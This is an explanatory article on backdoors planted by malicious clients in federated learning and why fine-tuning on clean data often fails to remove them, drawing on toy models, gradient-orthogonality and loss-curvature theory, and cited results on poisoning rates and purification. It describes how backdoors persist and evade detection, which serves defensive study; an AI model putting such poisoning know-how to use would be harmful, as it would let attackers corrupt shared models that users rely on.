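# Removing backdoors from federated models by fine-tuning on clean client data

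## Federated training, backdoors and who does the cleaning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each owner trains the shared model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2016, and the phone keyboard remains its best-known use. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestion among the features Google has trained this way, and mentions production systems at Apple and Meta.

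Federated training keeps private data, such as typed messages and medical scans, on participants' own devices or servers. But it also accepts model updates from participants whom nobody supervises, and a malicious one can implant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears in its input. If someone suspects a backdoor after training, an obvious response is to train the model further on clean data. This often fails to weaken the backdoor enough, partly because of how federated training combines participants' updates.

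### One round of federated averaging

The data owners are called clients, the party that coordinates them is the server, and the shared model is the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

A round begins when the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current weights. Every selected client runs ordinary gradient descent on its own examples, typically for several passes, and ends up with slightly different weights. The difference between these and the weights it received is its update, which it sends to the server. The server averages the updates, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and adds the result to the global model:

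$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples held by all clients selected in the round. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. An accepted update is one that the server has combined into the global model.

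If ten clients each hold 500 examples, each client's changes count for a tenth of the average. Suppose one of the model's weights is 0.500. Nine honest clients send changes to it that add up to +0.09, and a malicious tenth client sends +0.11. The changes total 0.20 and average 0.02, so the weight moves to 0.520. Without the tenth client, it would have moved to 0.510. Every other weight is averaged in the same way, and all ten clients continue training from the resulting model. If the tenth client held 1,500 examples, its share would rise to a quarter and the weight would move to 0.535. Because a client could lie about how much data it has, many security experiments give all clients equal shares, as *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, does.

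McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two digit recognisers gave a bad model when the two had started from different random weights. When the two had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either of them. Federated averaging starts every client from the same weights each round, so the global model can inherit what individual clients have learned. Presumably it can inherit a backdoor for the same reason.

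### What a backdoor is, and why an ordinary test misses it

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the example that most later work refers to, a detector for US traffic signs that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the stop sign carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The yellow square is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. "Speed limit" is the target class, the wrong label that the model then produces. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) also consider triggers that occur naturally in the picture, such as a racing stripe that makes the model classify a car as a bird.

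A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. The traffic-sign detector had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained counterpart, and an attack success rate of 90.3% on stop signs with the yellow square.

At those rates, on a validation set of 1,000 sign photographs without stickers, the honest detector would get about 900 right and the backdoored one about 893. None of the photographs activates the rule, so the score doesn't reveal it, and adding more photographs without stickers would not help. The accuracies for single classes reveal slightly more. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But a defender has no honest detector to compare with, and could easily mistake a difference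 of a few points in one class for random variation between training runs. Gu and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the attack on handwritten digits, and the error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

A real defender usually cannot compute the attack success rate, because doing so requires knowing the trigger. Researchers can measure it because they planted the trigger themselves.

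### What the server can see

The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot look for mislabelled stop signs. Often it cannot inspect individual updates either, because an update can leak information about the examples behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) builds on the fact that the server needs only the sum of the updates. Under secure aggregation, clients mask their updates cryptographically so that the server learns only that sum. In the example above, the server would receive 0.20 and could not tell whether it came from nine small contributions and a large one or from ten equal ones. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the computation required then limited the method to hundreds of users at a time. In 2024, Daly, Eichner and their co-authors described a version that handles thousands of clients per round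 and that Google had used for keyboard models.

Google has since moved its keyboard training to a different design, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates, and the training runs inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a server whose contents the operator cannot read. Only programs that appear in a public log can decrypt the uploads. A malicious client no longer computes its own update, but it still supplies its own examples, and the operator still cannot look at them. Any screening or cleaning that uses these data would have to be part of a published program. It would also have to finish before the decryption keys expire, which happens after 30 days in the paper's worked example.

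Even when the server can read every update, as some systems allow, it can struggle to identify the malicious ones. Dao and colleagues gave the server full visibility and tried six detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, against a backdoor with a simple fixed trigger. The best detector caught 83% of the malicious updates, but the experimenters had told it how many there were in each round. The second-best caught 67%, and roughly nine in ten of the updates it flagged were honest. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) explains that client data are usually non-IID, which means that clients hold different kinds of examples. Honest updates therefore differ considerably from one another, which makes a malicious one harder to detect.

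Defences are usually sorted by when they act. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three points. Before aggregation, the server can try to find and drop suspicious updates. During aggregation, it can replace the plain average with a more robust rule, such as Krum, which keeps the update most similar to the others. After aggregation, the remaining option is to repair the global model. *FAROS* (2026) uses the same split and describes the last group as repair after the server has accepted all contributions.

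"After aggregation" covers two different things, though. The examples that Dao and colleagues give limit the size of the global model's weights and add noise to them. In the 2023 survey, the term refers to repairing a model whose training is complete, which is usually what cleaning by fine-tuning means. This kind of repair is attractive because it can work on the global model alone, without anyone identifying the malicious update. Another option is to subtract the attacker's past updates, but Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCRUB-FL* that the server must then already know which clients were malicious, and must hold clean data to restore the model's performance afterwards.

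### Three things called cleaning by fine-tuning

Purification is any change to a trained model that aims to remove a backdoor while keeping clean accuracy. The simplest candidate is plain fine-tuning, which further trains all the weights on clean examples using only the ordinary loss. In a federation, the term covers at least three different procedures, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

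In server fine-tuning, the server trains the finished global model on its own small, clean dataset and then sends the result to everyone. If it works, it protects all clients at once, including those that never took part in training. The difficulty is getting the clean data. Wehbi and colleagues note that methods for cleaning finished models typically rely on a limited clean set at the server, but Dao and colleagues object that such a set contradicts the privacy guarantee that motivates federated learning. A server could collect public data instead, but these may not resemble the clients' data. McMahan and colleagues chose their original applications for federated learning partly because chat messages differ from Wikipedia text and phone snapshots differ from Flickr photographs.

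In local fine-tuning, each client downloads the global model and trains a private copy on its own examples. Some federations already do this because it is a common form of personalisation, which adapts the model to each client's data. It raises no privacy problem, and an honest, careful client can trust its data, but each client has few examples. The benchmark by Dao and colleagues allows at most 500 training examples per client, and McMahan and colleagues found that digit-recognition models trained on 600 examples each began to overfit after about 20 passes. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), Qin, Yao and colleagues let clients fine-tune their copies for up to 50 passes in one test on CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate did not change. Even when local fine-tuning succeeds, it protects only the client that does it, because the global model and every untuned copy keep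 the backdoor.

The remaining option is federated fine-tuning, in which honest clients keep training together and the server keeps averaging their updates. The data stay with the clients, but the global model learns from all the honest clients' data, and everyone who receives the new version gets whatever protection results. This option has by far the most data of the three. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set-up, 10 of 100 clients train in each round, so a round can use up to 5,000 images.

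Honest training can still be slow to remove a backdoor. Dao and colleagues stopped their attack and let normal training continue for 300 rounds. With a fixed trigger and plain averaging, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed above 50% for 263 of those rounds. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, it stayed above 50% for 48 rounds. The CIFAR-10 result is less dramatic than it looks, because the success rate had averaged only 58% in the last 30 rounds of the attack and did not have far to fall. Even so, more than 200 rounds of honest training reduced it very little.

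Unlike the other two methods, federated fine-tuning depends on the assumption that clients are honest. The experiment above simply assumed that the attack had ended. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that in a deployed system, training continues for as long as the model is in use, and a malicious client can be selected again at any time. Wu and colleagues ask clients to help decide which parts of the network to remove. Because some clients may be malicious, Wu and colleagues accept that they have no guaranteed clean data, and they design their voting procedure to limit what a malicious minority can do.

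### The defender's constraint

A defender can remove a backdoor by replacing all the model's weights with random numbers, but this also erases everything else the model had learned. With enough clean data, the defender could instead train a new model. The problem is only interesting when the defender has much less clean data or computing time than the original training used and wants to keep a model that is nearly as accurate as before. Anyone claiming that a method removes backdoors therefore has to report how often the backdoor still works, how accurate the model remains, and how much clean data the method needed.

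Wu and colleagues removed little-used neurons and adjusted extreme weights in models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. This lowered the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9%, but it also reduced test accuracy by 5.5%. When they added federated fine-tuning after removing the neurons, the accuracy loss shrank to 1.7%, but the attack success rate ended at 6.4%. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

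The clients in a federation together still hold roughly the data that trained the model, so they have enough data to retrain it from scratch. One obstacle is time. On Google's older system, a Japanese keyboard model took 38 days to complete 3,000 rounds, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues. The other obstacle is that nobody can certify the data as clean. Retraining would draw on the same population of clients, so whoever planted the backdoor could join in again.

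## Why training on clean examples barely moves a backdoor

Retraining from scratch starts from random weights, which contain no backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from the backdoored weights, and it removes the backdoor only if something in the training pushes the weights away from it. At each step, training computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The usual explanation of why clean examples fail to dislodge a backdoor goes like this:

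1. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not activate the parts of the model that respond to it.
2. The model already classifies clean examples well, so its loss on them is low and the gradient is small.
3. The gradient on clean examples therefore has almost no component along the weights that carry the backdoor.
4. Training moves the weights only along the gradient, so it leaves the backdoor in place.

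This explanation is almost exactly right for a very small model and a fair approximation for real networks. The "almost" in the third step matters in real networks, because plain fine-tuning does remove some backdoors.

### A model with two weights

Take a toy version of the traffic-sign detector that only tells speed-limit signs from stop signs. It computes one score,

$$\text{score} = a\,x + b\,s$$

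where $x$ is 1 for a speed-limit sign and −1 for a stop sign, and $s$ is 1 if the sign carries the yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "speed limit", and the model's confidence in that answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Suppose that training on poisoned data has produced $a = 4$ and $b = 10$. A plain stop sign scores −4, so the model correctly calls it a stop sign with 98% confidence. A stop sign with the sticker scores 6, and the model calls it a speed-limit sign with 99.8% confidence.

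With the usual classification loss, and with $y$ equal to 1 for a true speed-limit sign and 0 for a stop sign, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (p-y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (p-y)\,s$$

On every clean example $s$ is 0, so the gradient for $b$ is exactly zero, however badly the model does on clean signs. In this example, the low clean loss only slows changes to $a$.

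The one thing that still affects $b$ is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the examples are. With a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate (the step size) of 0.01, each step multiplies $b$ by 0.999995. After 10,000 steps, the share of $b$ that remains is

$$0.999995^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.05} \approx 0.951$$

So $b$ has fallen from 10 to about 9.5, while $a$ has grown from 4 to about 4.9 because a larger $a$ still lowers the clean loss a little. The stop sign with the sticker now scores 4.6, and the model still classifies it as a speed-limit sign with 99% confidence.

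If training continued, the backdoor would fail at about step 108,000, when $b$ would fall below $a$, which would have settled near 5.8. A client with 500 images and a batch size of 128 takes four steps per pass, so it would need about 27,000 passes. The attack success rate would stay at 100% for nearly all of that time, even as the backdoor weakened, because the rate depends only on which label scores highest, not on the margin.

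Adding honest clients doesn't remove the backdoor faster. In a federated round, every client receives $b = 10$, has no signs with stickers in its data, and returns an update for $b$ that is nearly zero. The average of ten such updates is also nearly zero. Real federations are more complicated, but this is consistent with Dao and colleagues' benchmark, where a backdoor survived more than 200 rounds of honest training.

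### From two weights to a network

A deep network can learn a weight that behaves like $b$, even though no one sets one aside for the trigger. The network has a feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, the last linear layer, which turns the features into class scores. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that the gradient of a class score with respect to a head weight is the feature that the weight multiplies. If the extractor has learned a feature that detects the trigger and equals zero on clean images, the head weight that multiplies it gets no gradient from those images. Something similar can happen in earlier layers, because many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that stays at zero on clean images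 passes no gradient back to the weights that feed it.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that channels carrying conventional backdoors in image classifiers show very low activity on clean images. It also reports an experiment in which new models were trained to imitate the outputs of backdoored classifiers on clean images. Attack success rates were close to 100% for the backdoored classifiers and close to zero for the new models. So a conventional backdoor leaves hardly any trace in a model's behaviour on clean images, which makes copying a model this way fairly safe but also gives fine-tuning on clean images very little to correct.

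*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives more qualified support. It tracked gradients under eight attacks in networks with a shortcut branch added beside the main one as a decoy to attract the backdoor. At the start, gradients were about the same size in both branches. Within the first six passes through the data, gradients from poisoned examples were more than 20 times as large in the shortcut as in the main branch under a simple patch attack, and more than 1,000 times as large under two other attacks. Gradients from clean examples were about equal in the two branches. A backdoor can thus concentrate in one part of a network, but clean examples still produced gradients in that part, at least early in training when the clean loss was high. An ordinary network has no decoy, so it may separate the backdoor from what it learns from clean data less neatly.

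### Perpendicular directions

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) make the general form of the argument in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They noticed that models learn a backdoor much faster than their ordinary task. After ten passes through CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a patch trigger, the attack success rate was already 100%, while clean accuracy was only 71%. They therefore treated poisoned training as continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another. The backdoor is the first task and the clean task is the second.

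Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights, $\theta_b^*$ for their values once the model has learned the backdoor, and $\theta_c^*$ for their values after it has also learned the clean task. The orthogonality assumption is that for every triggered input $x_b$,

$$\nabla_\theta f(x_b, \theta_b^*) \perp (\theta_c^* - \theta_b^*)$$

The left-hand side is the direction in weight space that changes the model's output $f$ on the triggered input fastest. The right-hand side is the total movement during clean training. If the two are perpendicular and the output changes in proportion to the change in weights, clean training does not change the output on the triggered input: $f(x_b, \theta_c^*) = f(x_b, \theta_b^*)$.

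Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The clean loss was not low when the second stage began, and the weights must have moved a good deal to gain 18 points of accuracy. This suggests that a backdoor can persist even without a low clean loss if the weights move in directions that don't affect it.

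For 13 attacks, Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the average gradient on clean examples and the average gradient on triggered ones. At the end of training, 12 of the angles were between 61° and 79°. The angle was 43° for the remaining attack, which uses combinations of ordinary image content as its trigger. Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal for a deep network, but the cosine of 70° is 0.34, so a step along one gradient also moves the model about a third as far along the other.

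An angle below 90° between the two gradients means that a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. If the backdoor gradient was computed from the loss towards the target class, which is how the paper defines the backdoor task, this overlap would slightly reinforce the backdoor during clean training. That may be part of why attacks whose features mix with clean ones are often hard to remove.

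For cases where the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the paper derives a bound:

$$\tilde r_b \le 2r_b + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde f_c(x_b)^2\big]$$

Here $r_b$ is the loss on triggered inputs before clean training, $\tilde r_b$ is the loss afterwards, and $\tilde f_c(x_b)$ is the change that clean training makes to the output on a triggered input. A low loss on triggered inputs means that the backdoor works. The last term shrinks as the overlap between clean and backdoor gradients shrinks, so a small overlap guarantees that the backdoor survives. A large overlap does not imply that clean training will weaken the backdoor, although Zhang and colleagues read it as a sign of this. The bound is only an upper limit, so the loss can stay low even when the bound is high.

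### How far clean training shifts the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues turn the same idea into a condition that a cleaning method should meet. They use the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near some starting point. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ may differ from one input to another, but it stays fixed during training. The change in output between two stages of training is then

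$$f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x) = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f_0(x),\ \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}} \big\rangle$$

They call this change the drift, and they measure forgetting by adding up the squared drift over a set of inputs $X$:

$$\Delta(X) = \big\lVert \nabla_\theta f_0(X)\,(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

The two-weight model is linear, so the formula is exact. For a stop sign with the sticker, the gradient of the score is $(-1, 1)$. Over 10,000 steps of clean training, the weights moved by $(+0.88, -0.49)$. The drift is therefore −0.88 − 0.49 = −1.37, which lowers the score from 6 to about 4.6. Most of the drift comes from $a$, not the trigger weight. Stop signs with and without the sticker share $a$, so when clean training changes $a$, it changes the score for both.

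To describe a complete cure, Zhu and colleagues reverse the order of the tasks. The model learns the clean task, then the backdoor, and then a cleaning task. The cleaned model should give the same outputs as one that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. Their Proposition 1 states what the inputs $x_u$ used for cleaning must satisfy:

$$\nabla_\theta f_0(x_u) \parallel (\theta_b^* - \theta_c^*), \qquad \nabla_\theta f_0(x_u) \perp (\theta_c^* - \theta_0)$$

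In this reversed order, $\theta_0$ is the initial model, $\theta_c^*$ is the model after learning the clean task, and $\theta_b^*$ is the model after then learning the backdoor. Under the first condition, cleaning must push the weights back along the direction in which the backdoor moved them. Under the second, it must push them perpendicular to the direction in which learning the clean task moved them, so that clean accuracy is preserved.

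The proof adds the parameter change that installed the backdoor to the one that removes it, and determines when their combined drift on triggered inputs is zero. Exactly reversing the first change achieves this, but so does any change that leaves the sum with no component along the triggered inputs' gradients. The proposition is therefore better read as describing one method that works in the linear model than as a condition every successful method must meet.

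Plain fine-tuning does nearly the opposite of what the recipe prescribes. It trains on the clean task itself, so it moves the weights along the clean direction, roughly perpendicular to the backdoor. If the defender in the toy model had stop signs with stickers and labelled them "stop", the gradient for $b$ would be nearly 1, and a single step would reduce $b$ about 200 times as much as weight decay does. Training on these signs alone would break the backdoor in about 350 steps, compared with 108,000. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the cleaning algorithm of Zhu and colleagues tries to construct inputs that behave like triggered ones.

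Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment to justify treating the two tasks as separable. After learning a patch backdoor, the model trained for 80 passes on the clean data, and the attack success rate stayed stable. This is weaker evidence of persistence than the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because the second stage still included 1% of the poisoned images, or about 50, which could have helped preserve the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues included them because the tasks share a head and so cannot be fully separated.

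### The loss around a backdoored model

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined what lies between the start and the end of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned image classifiers that carried four different backdoors, using all the clean data they had so that a shortage could not explain a failure. They then drew a straight line through weight space from the original model to the fine-tuned one and continued it for the same distance again:

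$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

They measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss at points along this line. The backdoor loss is low when the model still assigns triggered inputs to the target class. Between the original model ($t = 0$) and the fine-tuned one ($t = 1$), the clean loss fell steadily, while the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except the simple patch trigger. Slightly beyond the fine-tuned model, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate fell, with little effect on the clean loss.

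Going further along the same line damaged the backdoor, so the direction of fine-tuning was not exactly perpendicular to it. Fine-tuning stopped too soon, presumably because the clean loss was already low and there was little gradient left to follow. A low clean loss therefore seems to have protected the backdoor in this experiment, unlike in the one that began at 73% accuracy.

Wei and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order approximation. If the original model sits at a minimum of the backdoor loss, that loss grows with the square of the distance travelled:

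$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta_{\text{init}}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}})^{\top} H\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}})$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how strongly the loss curves in each direction. By this formula, moving twice as far in the same direction raises the backdoor loss four times as much. But a minimum can have flat directions, in which the $H$ term is zero and moving farther would not help remove the backdoor. The experiment suggests that fine-tuning does not usually move in a completely flat direction.

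*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) reports that backdoored models end up in sharper minima of the clean loss than models without a backdoor, so a small change to the weights in some directions raises that loss steeply. The paper measures sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. For four attacks on CIFAR-10, this eigenvalue ranged from 564 to 716 in the backdoored models. After the paper's purification method, which penalises sharpness, the eigenvalue was below 3 and the attack success rate was below 3%.

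They attribute the sharpness to the model having to fit two kinds of data at once. Their theorem gives this some support, but it shows only that the poisoned data raise an upper limit on the curvature, not that the curvature must rise. The measurements are better evidence. Even these do not establish that sharpness keeps the backdoor in place, since a method that moves the weights far enough could remove both the sharpness and the backdoor.

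### Networks do forget

Fine-tuning on clean data barely weakens a backdoor, even though neural networks often forget what they learned earlier. Training a network on a new task often makes its performance on an old one collapse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Clean examples barely move a backdoor partly because forgetting depends on how much the new task overlaps with the old one. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which more closely aligned tasks caused more forgetting, and clean examples overlap little with a conventional trigger. Still, the overlap isn't zero, and some experiments exploit it. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023), plain fine-tuning of the whole network cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 5% for all four attacks reported. The fine-tuning used about 1% of the training set,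 a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes.

The table shows this alongside the main results of Wei and colleagues, who used 5% of the training set. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and the same type of network. The patch trigger is a small sticker-like pattern, and the blended trigger is a pattern mixed into the image.

| Experiment | Weights trained | Attack success, patch | Clean accuracy, patch | Attack success, blended | Clean accuracy, blended |
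|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | All | 95.0% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 90.0% | 99.9% → 96.1% | 93.5% → 92.8% |
| Karim and colleagues, 2023 | All | 100% → 4.9% | 93.0% → 85.9% | 100% → 4.8% | 94.1% → 87.6% |
| Karim and colleagues, 2023 | Head only | 100% → 98.3% | 93.0% → 90.2% | 100% → 97.3% | 94.1% → 93.5% |

Plain fine-tuning of all the weights almost completely failed to remove the blended-trigger backdoor in one laboratory and almost completely succeeded in the other. The successful run had less clean data, but its clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 0.7 in the failed run. This suggests that it moved the weights much further and damaged both the clean task and the backdoor. Wei and colleagues also got mixed results with the other attacks they tested. Plain fine-tuning left two of them with success rates of 75% and 78%, and reduced another, whose trigger varies from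 image to image, to 1.7%. That last backdoor had survived the straight-line experiment in the same paper, where the defenders had more clean data. So the result can depend on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the attack.

Weight decay is too slow to explain the successful runs. With 500 images in batches of 128, 100 passes take about 400 steps, over which weight decay at the toy example's rate would shrink a weight by 0.2%. A more likely cause is that clean and triggered images share weights. Training only the feature extractor removed the backdoors about as well as training everything, while training only the head left 94% to 98% of the attacks working. This would be expected if the head weights for the trigger behave like $b$, while the layers underneath process both clean and triggered images. Changing those layers can disrupt the trigger feature even if no clean example activates it.

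The learning rate probably matters too, because ordinary gradient descent can settle in a minimum only if the largest curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. At a learning rate of 0.01 the limit is 200, so the backdoored models, which had curvatures of more than 500, could not have stayed where they were. They could have stayed at a learning rate of 0.001, which raises the limit to 2,000. Karim and colleagues do not make this argument, but it fits their finding that curvature fell to below 5 when they fine-tuned the whole network. It also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that plain fine-tuning against patch backdoors left attack success rates of 26% to 71% in models that sat in flatter regions, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary model.

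Training on clean examples does act against a backdoor, but the effect is weak and mostly indirect. Whether it is enough to remove the backdoor depends on how far the defender lets the weights move and how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose.

### Where the linear theory may fail

The theory behind the drift formula assumes that the gradients stay fixed, which is reasonable for very wide networks whose weights move only slightly. Successful cleaning often moves the weights much further. When Karim and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, the curvature fell more than a hundredfold. Under the squared-error loss that Zhang and colleagues use in their analysis, the curvature of a linear model, whose gradients are fixed, cannot change. The fine-tuning used a classification loss, which allows some change even in a linear model, but a drop this large makes it doubtful that the gradients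 stayed fixed.

The proofs also rely on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Zhang and colleagues assume a learning rate below a limit set by the clean gradients, but a large learning rate seems to help dislodge backdoors. The step that connects their bound to gradient overlap also assumes that the matrix of clean gradients is invertible. An invertible matrix must be square, so this would require as many clean examples as weights. ResNet-18, the network in most of their experiments, has about 11 million weights, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

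The experiment in which a backdoor survived 100 passes of clean training doesn't depend on the theory, so none of this undermines its result. But the theory can't be used to predict how many steps a real backdoor will last. A defender who measured a 75° angle before fine-tuning would know that the first few steps were unlikely to weaken the backdoor much, but would know much less about the effect of the ten-thousandth step.

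## Poisoning rate and the mixing of clean and backdoor features

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that plain fine-tuning has more trouble removing a backdoor learned from a few hundred poisoned images than one learned from ten thousand. They trained image classifiers centrally, on one pooled dataset, which let them vary the poisoning rate and keep everything else fixed.

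Low poisoning rates are the relevant ones in federated learning. If one of 100 clients with equal amounts of data poisons half its images, 0.5% of all the data is poisoned. This figure is only roughly comparable to a poisoning rate in centralized training, because averaging updates differs from training on pooled data and a malicious client also chooses how it trains.

### Fine-tuning at high and low rates

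Min and colleagues tested four attacks on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They set aside 2% of the training images (1,000) as the defender's clean data and poisoned 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.5% of the rest (9,800 to 245 images). Two attacks used the patch and blended triggers. The third, a sample-specific attack, adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image. The fourth, a label-consistent attack, puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Its poisoning rate cannot exceed 10%, because the target class makes up a tenth of the dataset.

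They then compared plain fine-tuning with training the head alone, at three learning rates each, and focused on settings that kept clean accuracy near 92%. Both methods worked at high poisoning rates (10% or more for the first three attacks and 5% or more for the label-consistent one). Training the head alone did better than plain fine-tuning, bringing every attack success rate below 5% while lowering clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

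At lower rates both methods failed. With the patch trigger at 1%, the attack success rate was still 99.83% after plain fine-tuning.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | After training the head only | After plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Patch | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
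| Sample-specific | 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| Sample-specific | 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 12.7% for the sample-specific attack is the only low figure, and that backdoor had worked only half the time to begin with. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern in two larger networks and on a dataset of German traffic signs.

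"Failed" here means that fine-tuning could not remove the backdoor while keeping the loss of clean accuracy to two or three points. Larger learning rates weakened the blended backdoor somewhat more, but they reduced accuracy by more than Min and colleagues would accept. The successful runs by Karim and colleagues lost about seven points, so they would also have counted as failures under this limit.

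Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate between 1%, 10% and 50% for three triggers and concluded that it hardly matters. They tested two cleaning methods that do more than plain fine-tuning. Fine-pruning first removes units that are inactive on clean images, and neural attention distillation trains the model to imitate the internal activity of a fine-tuned copy. The attack success rate ended below 6% in all 18 combinations of rate, trigger and method. But the average loss of clean accuracy was 4.6 points at a poisoning rate of 1%, compared with 2.4 at 10% and 3.2 at 50%. A low rate may therefore increase the accuracy lost in removing a backdoor without making removal impossible.

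### Where triggered inputs sit among the features

Min and colleagues looked for the cause in the output of the feature extractor. They plotted the features of half the CIFAR-10 test set, with and without the blended trigger, using t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional data into two dimensions and is designed to keep nearby points close together. The triggered images formed their own cluster in the model with 10% poisoning, but lay among the genuine images of the target class in the model with 1%.

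The traffic-sign example shows why this matters for the head. Suppose the extractor gives each sign two features, $u$ for how much it resembles a speed-limit sign and $v$ for the sticker. The head computes the score $a\,u + b\,v$, and a positive score again means "speed limit".

With separate features, a plain speed-limit sign might sit at $(3, 0)$, a plain stop sign at $(-3, 0)$, and a stop sign with a sticker at $(-3, 6)$. A head with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ gives the stickered sign a score of 9, so the backdoor works. A head with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ gives it a score of −3 without changing the scores of the two plain signs, so the defender only has to find this second head.

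With mixed features, the extractor maps the stop sign with a sticker to $(2.8, 0)$, close to where it maps a speed-limit sign. The stickered sign's score is $2.8a$ and a genuine speed-limit sign's is $3a$, so any head that classifies the genuine sign correctly also classifies the stickered one as a speed-limit sign. Training the head alone therefore cannot remove the backdoor, however much clean data the defender has.

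The table above fits this. In all five models where the attack success rate could still rise, training the head alone raised it slightly. If triggered images share the target class's features, a head that becomes more confident about the class will also become more confident about those images.

The idealised example does not explain one part of the high-rate result. In the example, clean signs give $b$ no gradient, so training the head on them would leave even a separate backdoor in place, much as Karim and colleagues found. But real features are rarely exactly zero, and Min and colleagues trained the head at learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, at least ten times what they used for the whole network. Steps that large may have been enough to move the head away from its old solution.

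They show that clean and backdoor features mix at low poisoning rates but don't explain why. A possible reason is the ratio of poisoned to genuine images in the target class. At 10% poisoning, about as many poisoned images as genuine ones carry the target label, and the model may learn separate features for such a large group. At 1%, only about one in eleven images with that label is poisoned, and the model may fit these more easily by linking the trigger to features it already uses for the class.

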